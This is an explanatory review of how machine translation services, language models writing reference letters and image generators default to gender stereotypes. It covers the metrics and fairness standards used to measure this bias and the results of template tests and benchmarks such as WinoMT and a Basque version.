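# Gender stereotyping in machine translation, generated reference letters and text-to-image models

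## What a gendered default is and how it is measured

Translation services, chatbots and image generators often have to supply a gender when the request doesn't specify one. The gender a system supplies is its *gendered default*. These defaults tend to follow old stereotypes about who does which job, and are usually male when no stereotype applies. A related problem arises when the request does state a gender and the system describes men and women in different terms.

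The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" translates as either "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", because the pronoun *o* can mean "he" or "she". Google Translate used to return only one of these translations. In *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, a post announcing that the website would now show both, Kuczmarski (2018) acknowledged that the earlier output had skewed masculine for words like "doctor" and "strong" and feminine for words like "nurse" and "beautiful".

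The prompt "a photo of a CEO" doesn't specify a gender, but an image generator will almost certainly produce a face that looks like a man's or a woman's.

Reference letters work differently because the person's name already indicates their gender. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for a letter recommending Emily, then makes the same request for Daniel, with the same job and achievements. The system doesn't have to guess either person's gender, but it can still stereotype them by describing Daniel as a driven leader and Emily as a warm colleague.

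### What a sentence discloses about gender

Languages differ in how much gender a speaker has to express. In genderless languages such as Turkish and Finnish, most nouns for people and the pronouns that refer to them carry no gender (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019, *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions*). The Finnish *hän* means "he" or "she" and contrasts only with *se*, "it". Speakers can specify gender with a separate word, such as the Turkish *erkek* (man), but the grammar never requires it. English has neutral nouns like "teacher" but gendered pronouns. In grammatical-gender languages such as French and Spanish, the noun usually changes depending on the person's gender, along with articles and adjectives, so "the teacher" in French is *l'enseignant* or *l'enseignante*.

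Basque has a few gendered forms, and Hungarian has a word for "actress" alongside a more general one for "actor". But most sentences about people at work present the same translation problem in both languages as in Turkish. English requires a gendered pronoun where the source gives no gender, and "he" and "she" are equally correct. Translating "she is a doctor" into Turkish removes the gender, so a system translating the result back into English has to choose one.

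The same thing happens from English to Spanish. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, give the example "The professor helped the kid". Spanish needs a gender for the professor (*profesor* or *profesora*) and one for the child. They also ran a pair of Finnish sentences, each with *hän*, through Google Translate and DeepL in February 2025. Both systems returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

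Neutral pronouns are not always ambiguous, however. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) includes an Indonesian sentence in which Isabella loves sports, Ali loves music, and *dia* (he or she) wants to become a professional athlete. The context indicates that *dia* is Isabella, so "he" would be a mistake. A gendered default can be observed only when nothing in the text settles the gender. Human translators can often resolve such ambiguity from the rest of the document, but researchers mostly test systems without it. Of the 133 papers that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed, 118 used single sentences.

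### How the systems produce their output

A translation model converts the source sentence into numbers that represent each word in its context, then builds the translation one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the translation so far, and adds one entry to the translation. The model learns these probabilities from sentences paired with human translations. According to Kuczmarski, Google's system learned from hundreds of millions of examples from the web.

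A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, also generates text one piece at a time. It continues from the text so far, which may start with a question, a request for a letter or a sentence to translate. Developers train these models mostly on text in single languages, as Savoldi and colleagues explain, and further training to follow instructions enables them to do many tasks, including translation. Each word changes the probabilities of the words after it. If the request contains "Emily", "she" becomes nearly certain, and adjectives that often appeared with "she" in the training text can become more likely too.

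In a text-to-image model, gender does not enter at any single word. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with three main parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. An image generator starts from random noise and refines it over repeated steps, guided by those numbers. The generator works on a compressed version of the image to save computation, and a third component expands the result into pixels. Different starting noise produces a different picture, so one prompt can yield a man on the first attempt and a woman on the next.

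How a system chooses its output from probabilities matters as much as the probabilities themselves. Suppose a training text has 100 sentences about an accountant, 70 with "he" and 30 with "she". A model that has learned this split perfectly assigns "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3 when translating a new sentence that doesn't indicate the accountant's gender. If the system always outputs the most likely word, 100 such translations will all use "he", as they would with a 51:49 split. If it instead samples, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 70 will use "he" and 30 will use "she".

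Chatbots often fall between the two, because a setting called temperature can make the likelier option even more likely before the system picks one at random. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, so 70:30 becomes roughly 84:16.

*How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) calls the two extremes deterministic and probabilistic translators, and counts Google Translate as deterministic. Newer results are similar. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) had six systems translate English texts covering 436 occupations into Greek and French, with about 22 texts per occupation. On average, 293 of the occupations were always translated in the same gender, and only about 30 showed a fairly even mix. This doesn't prove that choosing the most likely word causes the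 pattern, since a model may also have learned lopsided probabilities.

Sampling has drawbacks too. The same doctor could be "he" on one page of a translated document and "she" on the next. Sampling also preserves a gender split only if the model has learned that split correctly. Image generators use random noise for every picture, yet they often exaggerate the majority in their training data, according to Smith and colleagues.

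### Putting a number on the default

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues point out that a single translation of an ambiguous sentence can't be called biased or unbiased, because both genders are valid. A gendered default can be seen only by counting genders across many outputs. The usual method is a template test, which puts each occupation from a long list into the same sentence or prompt, such as "a photo of a ...", and records the gender in each output.

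The simplest measure is the *male share*, the percentage of gendered outputs that are masculine. For images, software or a human reviewer judges gender from each face, so the figure describes apparent gender. Most counts, and the official statistics researchers compare them with, have only two categories and so leave out non-binary people.

A male share of 95% means one thing for mechanics and another for librarians. To take account of this, Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compare pictures with the workforce share, the percentage of women among people who actually hold the job. Their *amplification gap* is a subtraction:

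amplification gap = percentage of women in the output − percentage of women in the workforce

In US figures for 2023, 31% of chief executives are women. If a generator showed women in 5% of its pictures of chief executives, the gap would be 5 − 31 = −26 percentage points. A negative gap means that women make up a smaller share of the output than of people in the job.

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues use a relative version and divide the difference by the reference share. The same invented result then gives (5 − 31) / 31, or −0.84, so women appear 84% less often than they would at the reference share. The two measures can rank jobs differently. If a job is 4% female and no women appear in the output, the gap is only −4 points, but the relative score is −1, the worst possible.

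Averaging the gaps across jobs can hide stereotyping. Suppose a system shows nurses as 97% female when the workforce share is 87%, and engineers as 6% female when it is 16%. The gaps are +10 and −10 points, so their mean is zero, although the system has exaggerated both stereotypes. Small samples also make the measured shares imprecise. With 100 pictures per job, Gupta and Brown put the margin of error at about 10 points either way when the true split is near even; with 20 pictures it is about 20.

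### What a fair result would be

The amplification gap depends on a standard for what the output should look like, and researchers disagree on that standard. Some want equal shares of women and men, others want shares that match the workforce, and others want systems to leave gender unspecified wherever the input does.

The case for equal shares of men and women is that an unspecified CEO could be anyone. Past hiring explains why most chief executives are men, but it gives no reason why an imaginary one should be. The standard also needs no labour statistics and works the same way in every country. Farkas and Németh reject it because most occupations are not evenly split, so a system that departs from 50:50 may only be reflecting the social world. A deterministic translator also cannot use "she" for a doctor half the time when given the same sentence, because it returns the same translation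 each time. At best, it can use "she" for some jobs and "he" for others in equal numbers.

Workforce shares are attractive because anyone can check them. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) defend the value of descriptive accuracy by imagining a camera that blurs out anything morally objectionable, which would be useless for identifying a robber. Similarly, they argue, removing bias from a language system can remove true and ethically useful information, while leaving the bias in can perpetuate it. They regard this as a dilemma and don't claim that accuracy should always take priority. For pictures, the argument from accuracy gets some support from user studies cited by Smith and colleagues, in which images changed people's beliefs about how groups are distributed in the real world.

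But "the workforce" can be defined in more than one way. Farkas and Németh had to decide whether English translations of Hungarian sentences should match the Hungarian or the American workforce, and tested both. Gupta and Brown needed a figure for "cleaner", but in the United States janitors are about 29% female and housekeeping cleaners about 89%. They used a weighted average of 46%, which may not match anyone's idea of a cleaner. Statistics about doctors in general also can't establish the gender of a particular doctor in a user's sentence.

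People who accept workforce shares as a benchmark can still disagree about a single translation. Farkas and Németh compare each result with the best that a deterministic translator could do. If a job is 60% female, "she" misrepresents the 40% who are men and gets 40 error points, the minimum possible. "He" gets 60. The bias score is the excess over the minimum, divided by the minimum: (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5. A translator that always returns the majority gender therefore scores zero. British plumbers were 98% male in 2023 and higher-education teachers 56% male, so "he" would score zero for both. *Gender bias in machine learning*, a study that uses these British figures, classes a masculine "professor" as stereotypical because the profession is nearly balanced. That seems the better classification, since calling every professor "he" leaves out 44% of them.

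The third standard, which doesn't use shares, is that a translation shouldn't give a gender if the source doesn't. Zahraei and Emami apply this strictly. One of their Finnish test items mentions a king and a queen and then uses *hän*, and the reference translation continues "One is helpful and kind." They preferred "one" to "they" because "they" can also be plural, and they accept that the result may sound unnatural. For translation this is the most faithful of the standards, since it requires the system to add nothing. It is close to impossible to meet in a portrait. It is also the hardest standard to meet in languages like Greek and French, where the systems that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested kept the ambiguity in fewer than 15% of cases on average.

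Readers can assume a person's gender even when the wording is neutral. *Beyond She and He*, a paper on the effects of gender-neutral pronouns, describes an experiment in which people read about a person in Finnish or Turkish and then picked the photograph they thought showed that person. Most picked a photograph of a man.

The same output can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. Gupta and Brown found that 55% of the social workers pictured by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an openly available image generator, were women. That is within the margin of error of an equal split, but 27 points below the workforce share of 82%. The same model's construction workers were all men, which is 50 points from an equal split but only 4 from the workforce share. Other results fail both standards. Most of the translation systems in *Assumed Identities* used masculine forms for French secretaries more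 than 80% of the time, although over 90% of secretaries in France are women.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, conclude from disagreements of this kind that no single target suits every purpose. They propose that users openly declare a target and then measure how far the output departs from it. Their experiments mainly concern skin tone, but the reasoning also applies to gender. The proposal leaves open how large a departure is acceptable, and Smith and colleagues complain that most studies of image generators never specify this. Without a tolerance, such as 5 points either side of the target, researchers can report the distance but cannot judge whether a system has passed.

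### Why letters need a different standard

None of these standards suits a reference letter. The request supplies a record of work, so the sensible standard is that equal records should receive equal descriptions. Emily is a woman, so a system that called her "he" in half of its letters would be wrong. The share of women among chief executives is also irrelevant, because it doesn't show how well she ran her department.

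Researchers who compare such descriptions often distinguish *agentic language*, words about achievement and leadership such as "ambitious" or "decisive", from *communal language*, words about warmth and helpfulness such as "caring" or "supportive". Both are forms of praise, but it is a problem when a man and a woman with the same record receive different kinds, especially if the job is a leadership position.

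Matching ordinary usage does not make a reference letter fair. Gygax and colleagues cite evidence that verbs of agency appear near "men" more often than near "women". A language model that reproduced ordinary usage perfectly would carry that pattern into its letters, and a letter that reflects how people write about women on average could still be unfair to Emily.

The matching test is a name-swap experiment, which keeps the request the same except for the person's name or gender and compares the results. Deery and Bailey mention orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen so that the panel cannot see their gender. A name swap checks whether knowing the person's gender changes the letter. One pair of letters is not enough, because sampling makes two letters differ even when the name stays the same. In an invented example, 200 letters for Daniel average six agentic words each and 200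 for Emily average four. The person's record could not explain this difference, because it is the same in every request.

The method has weak points. A name can suggest age, ethnicity or class as well as gender, so careful researchers use many names. Word counts ignore context, so they count "leader" even in "not yet a leader". And when a request gives little more than a name and a job title, the system has to make up the achievements too. The researcher then can't hold the candidates' records equal and has to compare the invented careers as well as the adjectives.

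## Template tests of public translation services

A researcher needs only a list of jobs and one short sentence, such as the Turkish "o bir ..." ("he or she is a ..."), to run a template test on a translation service. Only the job changes, so if the service translates "o" as "she" for a nurse and "he" for an engineer, the difference must come from the word for the job.

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, ran the test that later studies often return to. They took 1,019 occupations from US labour statistics and put each into a sentence in twelve languages: Malay, Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Armenian, Bengali, Japanese, Turkish, Yoruba, Basque, Swahili and Chinese. They sent the sentences to Google Translate through its API, which lets programs use the service without the website. Their methods section dates the work to April 2018, but a later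 passage says August. Both dates are before Google began showing paired translations on its website that December, so the results describe the older service.

### How often "he" came back

Averaged over jobs and languages, 58.9% of the translations had a masculine pronoun, 11.8% a feminine one and 15.9% a neutral one. The researchers could not extract a pronoun from the remaining 13.4%.

The gender used in translations varied by field of work. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), 71.6% of translations were masculine and 4.2% feminine, compared with 49.6% and 23.3% in healthcare. "He" was still twice as common as "she" in healthcare, although women made up 75% of US healthcare practitioners and 87% of healthcare support workers.

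Job stereotypes explain only part of the skew toward masculine translations. Women held 72% of American office and administrative jobs and 3% of construction and extraction jobs, yet the translations were similar, at 59% masculine and 11% feminine for office jobs and 62% and 9% for construction jobs. A system that had only learned who does which job would have used the feminine much more often for office jobs than for construction jobs. The male default seems to have applied in almost every field, and stereotypes made it stronger in engineering and weaker in nursing.

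The source language mattered even more than the field:

| Source language | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | No pronoun found | Feminine share of gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 88.4% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 4% |
| Turkish | 62.8% | 2.7% | 18.7% | 15.7% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 58.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 37% |
| Basque | 5.5% | 0.4% | 58.6% | 35.5% | 7% |
| All twelve | 58.9% | 11.8% | 15.9% | 13.4% | 17% |

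Some of this spread probably comes from the test sentences. The Basque template, "... bat da", has no pronoun, and the Japanese one begins with "that person", so the service can easily avoid "he" and "she" in both. Basque's low masculine figure is therefore weak evidence of fairness. The masculine default reappears when the target language requires a gendered noun, as Spanish and French usually do. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) reports that every system tested favoured masculine forms for Basque job titles.

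One of the Hungarian sentences uses *ápolónő* for "nurse". The ending *-nő* means "woman", so "she" is the correct translation. If other job titles on the list had the same ending, the feminine share for Hungarian overstates how often the system chooses "she" when the source doesn't specify gender.

Prates and colleagues also tested 21 adjectives, with much less data. Translations were feminine 36% of the time for "shy" and never for "guilty", but the percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, so 36% appears to mean four translations out of eleven.

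### Setting the pronouns against the workforce

Could the service just have been reflecting a workforce with more men in it? To check, it helps to leave out the translations with no gender:

women's share of gendered pronouns = 11.8 / (11.8 + 58.9) = 16.6%

Women held 41.3% of the listed jobs according to the study's table of occupations, which makes the amplification gap about −25 percentage points. The study instead compares 11.8%, the feminine share of *all* translations, with 35.9%, women's average share across individual occupations. It doesn't reconcile the two workforce figures. With the 35.9% figure, the gap for gendered pronouns shrinks to −19 points, which is still large.

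The 17% is less certain because some outputs had no recoverable pronoun. Women's share would be 14% if all of those outputs were masculine and 30% if all were feminine. Neither extreme is likely, and even 30% is below both workforce figures. The neutral translations didn't assign a gender to anyone, so counting them as failures to use "she", as the 11.8% figure in effect does, makes the service look worse than it was.

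Farkas and Németh object to this kind of comparison because even the best deterministic translator can't match the workforce exactly. The 2018 data allow a rough correction. A translator that gave every job the majority gender of its field, based on the 22 fields in the US statistics, would produce "she" for 285 of the 1,019 jobs, or 28%. Measured against that, Google Translate's 17% was about 11 points short instead of 25.

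The total also depends on how the list divides the labour market. It has 264 production jobs and 22 in education, and each job counts once however many people do it. A list with more kinds of teacher and fewer kinds of machine operator would have produced a higher feminine share from the same service.

### Hungarian jobs in April 2020

Farkas and Németh designed their own test to address the objection. They used 742 Hungarian occupations and removed titles that reveal the person's gender, such as *védőnő*, a female health worker. They collected all the translations in April 2020, but the journal version came out only in 2022, with "real-world oriented" replacing "optimal" in the title.

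They defined the majority gender, which their optimal translator always returns, in three ways: by the 2011 Hungarian census, by US labour statistics from the same year, and by a survey of Hungarians' opinions. In the survey, 1,000 adults each rated 20 jobs on a six-point scale from "very masculine" to "very feminine", which gave 200 ratings for each of 100 jobs.

Google Translate returned "he" for 79% of the 742 jobs and "she" for 21%. For 35% of jobs, the pronoun was wrong, meaning it did not match the majority gender in the Hungarian census. It used "he" for 67% of the jobs with a female majority, but "she" for only 14% of those with a male majority. The pattern was similar when the pronouns were compared with US statistics, with error rates of 73% and 22%. These error rates are better evidence of a male default than the 2018 totals, because a translator that followed the majority would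 have made no errors.

The size of the bias score needs more careful interpretation, because the formula divides by the minority's share and gives very large scores when that share is tiny. Translating the pronoun for Hungarian statisticians, 73% of whom are women, as "he" scores only 1.7. The highest score in the Hungarian comparison was 173, which is possible only if one gender holds less than 1% of the jobs. This probably explains why the building industry had the highest average score of any sector, and why the bias there was against men. A few translations of "she" for jobs that almost only men do can outweigh many ordinary errors in the other direction.

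For the 100 surveyed jobs, 20 translations went against what respondents thought and 30 went against the census. Farkas and Németh suggest that this is to be expected because a translation system learns from what people write about jobs, and perceptions change more slowly than the workforce. The explanation is plausible, especially as only a fifth of respondents said they had judged jobs by the proportion of men and women in them. Most had gone by the physical abilities or personality they associated with the work.

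Still, the difference is ten jobs on a list that doesn't represent all occupations, and the census was nine years older than the translations. The male default also remained when the benchmark was people's perceptions of the jobs. Half of the jobs people saw as feminine were translated as "he", while only 4.5% of those they saw as masculine were translated as "she".

The wording of the sentence also affected the results. Adding "good" before the job title changed "she" to "he" for 5% of jobs, and adding "very bad" did so for 12%. Almost no jobs changed from "he" to "she". With "very bad" in the sentence, only 9% of jobs were still translated with "she". Even starting the sentence with a capital letter, or leaving out the Hungarian word for "a", could change the pronoun. A template test uses the same wording for every job, so it can compare jobs fairly, but its overall percentage depends on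 the wording chosen.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests show the same default in services that have changed considerably since 2018. *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT* (Oprea, 2025) compared the two systems on 175 constructed sentences and five target languages. The sentences included job titles, ambiguous pronouns, adjectives and words associated with prestige, and Oprea coded the translations by hand. Both systems tended towards masculine forms. ChatGPT offered alternatives in another gender more often, but its main translations followed a similar pattern to Google's. Oprea limits the findings to these sentences at one point in time and doesn't draw conclusions from them about how the systems work.

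In *Gender Bias in English-to-Greek Machine Translation*, Gkovedarou, Daems and De Bruyne (2025) tested the translation services Google Translate and DeepL. They put 40 jobs into the sentence "The ... finished the work" and added variants with an adjective ("the sassy assistant") or a pronoun. In the 160 sentences they classed as ambiguous, Google Translate used masculine forms 74.4% of the time and feminine forms 8.1%, while DeepL used them 70.6% and 13.1% of the time. Among translations with a single gender, about 90% of Google's and 84% of DeepL's were masculine.

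Neither service gave a feminine translation for any of the 20 jobs held mostly by men. For the 20 jobs held mostly by women, most translations were still masculine, 66% for Google and 55% for DeepL. As in 2018, the male default was weaker for some jobs but almost never became a female default.

Another 17.5% of Google's translations contained errors, mostly in sentences with a singular "their". Google translated "The guard finished their work" as a sentence about a male guard who finished the work of several people. These sentences can refer to a non-binary person, so counting them as ordinary ambiguous sentences mixes two problems.

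Xu and Mendes (2026), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, tested the public sites of Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Each of their 120 sentences mentions two people and has a pronoun that indicates the gender of only one. The services translated the other person as a man in 54% to 66% of cases, which seems much milder than the Greek result.

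The figures are less reassuring when split by job. For the 60 people in stereotypically male jobs, Google never used a feminine form, while DeepL used one once, ChatGPT 7 times and DeepSeek 14 times. For the 60 people in stereotypically female jobs, Google used a feminine form 46 times.

The sentences may have encouraged this. In "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery", Xu and Mendes take "she" to be the mechanic, so the clerk's gender is open. A service that links "she" to the clerk instead will make the clerk a woman, and this parsing error will count as stereotyping. Every sentence in the sample pairs its pronoun with a job that goes against stereotype, so such errors would tend to push the results in the same direction. A one-person template doesn't have this problem. The versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek in the test, GPT-4o and V3, also date from 2024.

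Some translation services remove women whom the source text explicitly includes. For *Lost in translation?*, Link (2025) wrote 24 German sentences with forms such as *Lehrer\*innen*, which covers teachers of any gender, and translated them into Italian and English. Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft's Bing mostly ignored these forms, and in Italian they always used the masculine for the student. ChatGPT fully conveyed the original intention in 15 of the 24 Italian translations, while the three translation services never did. Kayser-Bril had earlier reported similar losses in *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, based on a small test for AlgorithmWatch.

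Link's English results are harder to interpret. She counted the translation "The teachers explain the topic to the students" as a failure because it loses the deliberate signal in the German, but the English doesn't exclude anyone.

*La representación de género en la traducción automática* (Rózsavári, 2026) examines Google's translations from Hungarian into Spanish.

### Real sentences and what the user sees

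People rarely ask a translation service to translate only "he or she is an engineer." Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal (2024), in *Gender Bias and Contextual Sensitivity in Machine Translation*, instead used 1,734 Turkish sentences from film subtitles. Each sentence expressed an emotion such as anger or shame and left out the subject, as Turkish speakers often do. Half of the people were women in the original film, but the sentence alone didn't reveal the person's gender.

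The researchers counted a translation as correct if it offered both genders or avoided a pronoun. Google Translate did this for 72% of the sentences, Google's chatbot Gemini for 28%, DeepL for 23% and ChatGPT for 3%. When Google Translate returned a single gendered pronoun, it was usually "he" for each of the six emotions. ChatGPT used "he" for nearly all the sentences about anger, pride and fear, and "she" more often for sadness, shame and joy.

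When they restored the surrounding text, which settled the person's gender, the ranking reversed. ChatGPT got 98% right, Gemini 95% and DeepL 92%. Google Translate got only 52.5% right, little better than always answering "he". These results are for 2024 versions, but they show a limitation of template tests. A template deliberately removes context, so it can't distinguish a service that uses context well from one that ignores it. For someone translating a whole letter about a named woman, how well the service uses context matters more than how it handles isolated sentences.

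The subtitle study also seems to contradict Oprea, who found that ChatGPT offered alternatives more often than Google Translate. The language pairs may explain this, since the result of comparing two services can depend on the languages chosen. Google shows paired translations for some languages, including Turkish into English, but Gkovedarou and colleagues note that it did not for Greek. DeepL offered them for Greek, but inconsistently.

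Results also depend on which part of a translation service is tested. Farkas and Németh used Google's document function, which returned one pronoun per sentence. While they were preparing the study, the website began to show both genders for single Hungarian sentences. Their 79% was accurate for documents, but it did not describe what the website showed for the same sentences a few months later. Researchers can also misreport the website's output if they record only the main translation when the page shows an alternative beside it.

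The system behind a service can also change while the name stays the same. MultiLingual's *Beyond the Marketing*, a trade-press article, reports that Google names Gemini 3 Pro as its translation engine, while OpenAI hasn't disclosed which model runs its translation page. Prates and colleagues warned in 2018 that they couldn't guarantee their results would be reproducible, because Google could change the algorithm. For Hungarian, feminine pronouns made up 37% of gendered pronouns in their test and 21% in a test two years later, but the job lists and the channel had changed, and possibly the model too, so the drop can't be attributed to the service alone.

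These weaknesses come with a test simple enough for a few people to run on a thousand jobs and for others to repeat. To repeat it properly, others need the exact sentences, the date, the channel and every translation shown on the page. For example, in August 2020, a user who typed the Hungarian for "he or she is a doctor" into Google Translate saw both a "he" and a "she" translation. A user who typed several such sentences at once saw only one pronoun for each, including "he" for the doctor.

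## Benchmark experiments on current translation models

A benchmark is a fixed set of test sentences and scoring rules. Researchers can run the same sentences through a dozen systems, including models without a public website, and others can rerun them on later models.

The simplest template tests use only sentences that leave a person's gender open, but some benchmarks also include sentences that reveal it. A translation can get the gender in these sentences right or wrong, so the score is an accuracy rate. Sentences that leave the gender open need a separate score, based on counts of masculine and feminine translations.

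### When the source reveals the gender

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) describes WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences that many later benchmarks build on. A typical sentence is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." Here "her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should have *la doctora*. Men and women appear about equally often, both in jobs that fit the stereotype and in jobs that don't. Software finds the word for "doctor" in the translation and works out its gender from its form. Its results matched the judgements of native speakers 87% of the time, while the speakers agreed with each other 90% of the time.

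In 2019, Google Translate gave the right gender in 64% of French translations, 53% of Spanish ones and 40% of Italian ones. Adding stereotyped adjectives, "pretty" before mentions of women and "handsome" before mentions of men, raised its Spanish accuracy by ten percentage points, even though the pronouns already showed each person's gender.

Those systems are long out of date, but the gap between men and women remains. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested several open models on WinoMT, translating from English into Italian. The best of the three language models was TowerInstruct, which was tuned for translation. It gave the right gender for 72.9% of the men and 52.0% of the women.

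Its overall score was 58.6%, lower than the average of those two figures. The three figures are consistent only if WinoMT's 240 sentences with neutral pronouns all count as errors, in which case no system could score above 94%. The separate figures for men and women avoid this problem, but they include some sentences in which the software found no gender (about 13% of the total for TowerInstruct), which also count as errors.

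A system can also be right by luck. If it makes every librarian a woman, it will be right whenever the librarian is "she". Manna and colleagues therefore compared pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" or "she", and gave credit only when both translations were right. TowerInstruct managed this for 36.7% of pairs. mBART, an older translation model, did slightly better at 38.5%. (They also made a version with "they" to measure a model's default gender, which they call Prior Bias.)

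German job titles often show the person's gender, so German sentences can contain stronger gender clues than English ones. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) used a German version of WinoMT to test Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate, DeepL and SYSTRAN. Most of these systems still showed gender bias.

### Fifteen systems and 1,827 Basque sentences

Translating WinoMT into Basque changes what it tests, because Basque has no separate words for "he" and "she". The clue to a person's gender disappears, and English sentences that differ only in the pronoun become identical. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, published in March 2026, describes a Basque version of WinoMT. GPT-4o produced a first translation, which the researchers corrected. They also adapted details such as currency and emergency numbers and removed the duplicates, leaving 1,827 sentences.

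They translated these into Spanish with fifteen systems and into French with fourteen. Claude Sonnet 4, which was also one of the systems tested, picked out the job titles and their articles from the translations. In a manual check of 100 sentences, it was right 95.5% of the time. The researchers then compared the share of feminine translations for each job with figures from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service.

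The table gives the correlation between women's share of a job and feminine translations. A value of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| System | Type | Into Spanish | Into French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General language model | 0.487 | 0.424 |
| NLLB-200 3.3B | Open translation model | 0.440 | 0.430 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | Llama adapted to Basque | 0.409 | 0.352 |
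| Google Translate | Public service | 0.390 | 0.359 |
| MADLAD-400 3B | Open translation model | 0.385 | 0.195 |
| HiTZ MT | Open translation model | 0.369 | not available |
| Batua | Basque public service | 0.320 | 0.280 |
| Itzuli | Basque public service | 0.284 | 0.258 |
| SalamandraTA 7B | Language model tuned for translation | 0.276 | 0.354 |
| Latxa 3.1 8B | Llama adapted to Basque | 0.270 | 0.311 |
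| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General language model | 0.259 | 0.275 |
| Elia | Basque public service | 0.246 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General language model | 0.215 | 0.254 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General language model | 0.191 | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General language model | 0.066 | 0.158 |

Even the highest correlation, GPT-5's 0.487 for Spanish, is moderate. Its square is 0.24, so the workforce figures account for about a quarter of the variation between jobs in those translations. The lowest correlations are hard to distinguish from zero because the list has only 78 occupations. Training on Basque seems to help, since each Latxa model scores higher than the Llama model of the same size.

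A high correlation doesn't mean that feminine forms appear as often as women do in each job. Suppose women hold 90%, 50% and 10% of three jobs, and a system uses feminine forms for them 9%, 5% and 1% of the time. The correlation is 1, but feminine forms appear only a tenth as often as they should. Something similar happened in the Basque test, where every system, including those with the best correlations, favoured masculine forms in both languages.

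The newest systems tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025. The researchers ran GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have changed its results.

### What a masculine score of 23.4 means

To measure the size of the masculine preference for each job, the researchers used GRAPE (short for "Gender Ratio Probabilities"), the relative version of the amplification gap from Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues:

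GRAPE = observed share / reference share − 1

A score of 1 means that a gender appears twice as often as in the reference figures. Averaged across the systems, the highest masculine score in the Basque test was 23.4, for housekeepers in Spanish. Men are 3.5% of housekeepers in the Basque figures, so the masculine share of the translations is (23.4 + 1) × 3.5%, or about 85%.

The same calculation for other jobs held mostly by women gives a surprising result:

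| Job | Women in the workforce | Masculine GRAPE, Spanish | Implied masculine share, Spanish | Implied masculine share, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 85% | 90% |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 98% | 99% |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 93% | 95% |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 95% | 95% |

Housekeepers have by far the worst score, but their translations are the least masculine of the four. As with Farkas and Németh's bias score, dividing by a tiny share of men inflates the result. A system that translated every worker as a man would score 27.6 for housekeepers but only 6.2 for hairdressers. In percentage points, the amplification gap is nearly the same for both jobs, at about −82 for housekeepers and −81 for hairdressers. GRAPE is useful for comparing systems on one job, but differences in masculine scores between jobs mostly reflect how few men do them.

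Tailors are also a doubtful case. Stanovsky and colleagues list the Spanish *sastre* (tailor) among the words that have no feminine form, which may explain some of the 98%.

The averages combine systems with different results. For housekeepers in Spanish, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek and the Basque service Elia were furthest from the workforce figures, while GPT-5, NLLB-200 and the larger Latxa model were closer. The opposite error was rare, with feminine forms appearing more than twice as often as expected in only ten cases, most of them mistranslations. One model, for example, translated *ertzain*, a Basque police officer, as *la Ertzaintza*, a feminine noun that names the police force. Nurses were the only group for whom several systems consistently used mostly feminine forms, and their feminine scores were just 0.18 in Spanish and 0.16 in French.

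The researchers also tested whether systems translate a sentence into Basque less well when it is about a woman than when it is about a man. They made masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences. Most of the differences in quality were small and not statistically significant. The bias measured with this benchmark is mainly in the gender that systems add when they translate out of Basque.

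### Both kinds of sentence in transcribed speech

WinoMT and its Basque version consist of invented sentences about people at work. For *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) instead took English sentences from a collection of transcribed speech and translated them into Italian with mBART and a version of TowerInstruct. A linguist marked each person in the English as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, then marked every Italian word that gave the person a gender.

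This makes it possible to score both kinds of sentence in the same texts:

| Gender in English → gender in Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous → masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous → feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Masculine → masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Masculine → feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Feminine → feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Feminine → masculine | 8 | 25 |

When the English didn't specify gender but the Italian translation did, the translation was masculine 86% of the time for TowerInstruct and 88% for mBART. Both models did much better when the English made the gender clear. TowerInstruct used a masculine form for 8 of 112 women (7%), and mBART did so for 25 of 113 (22%). Together, the models used a feminine form for only two men.

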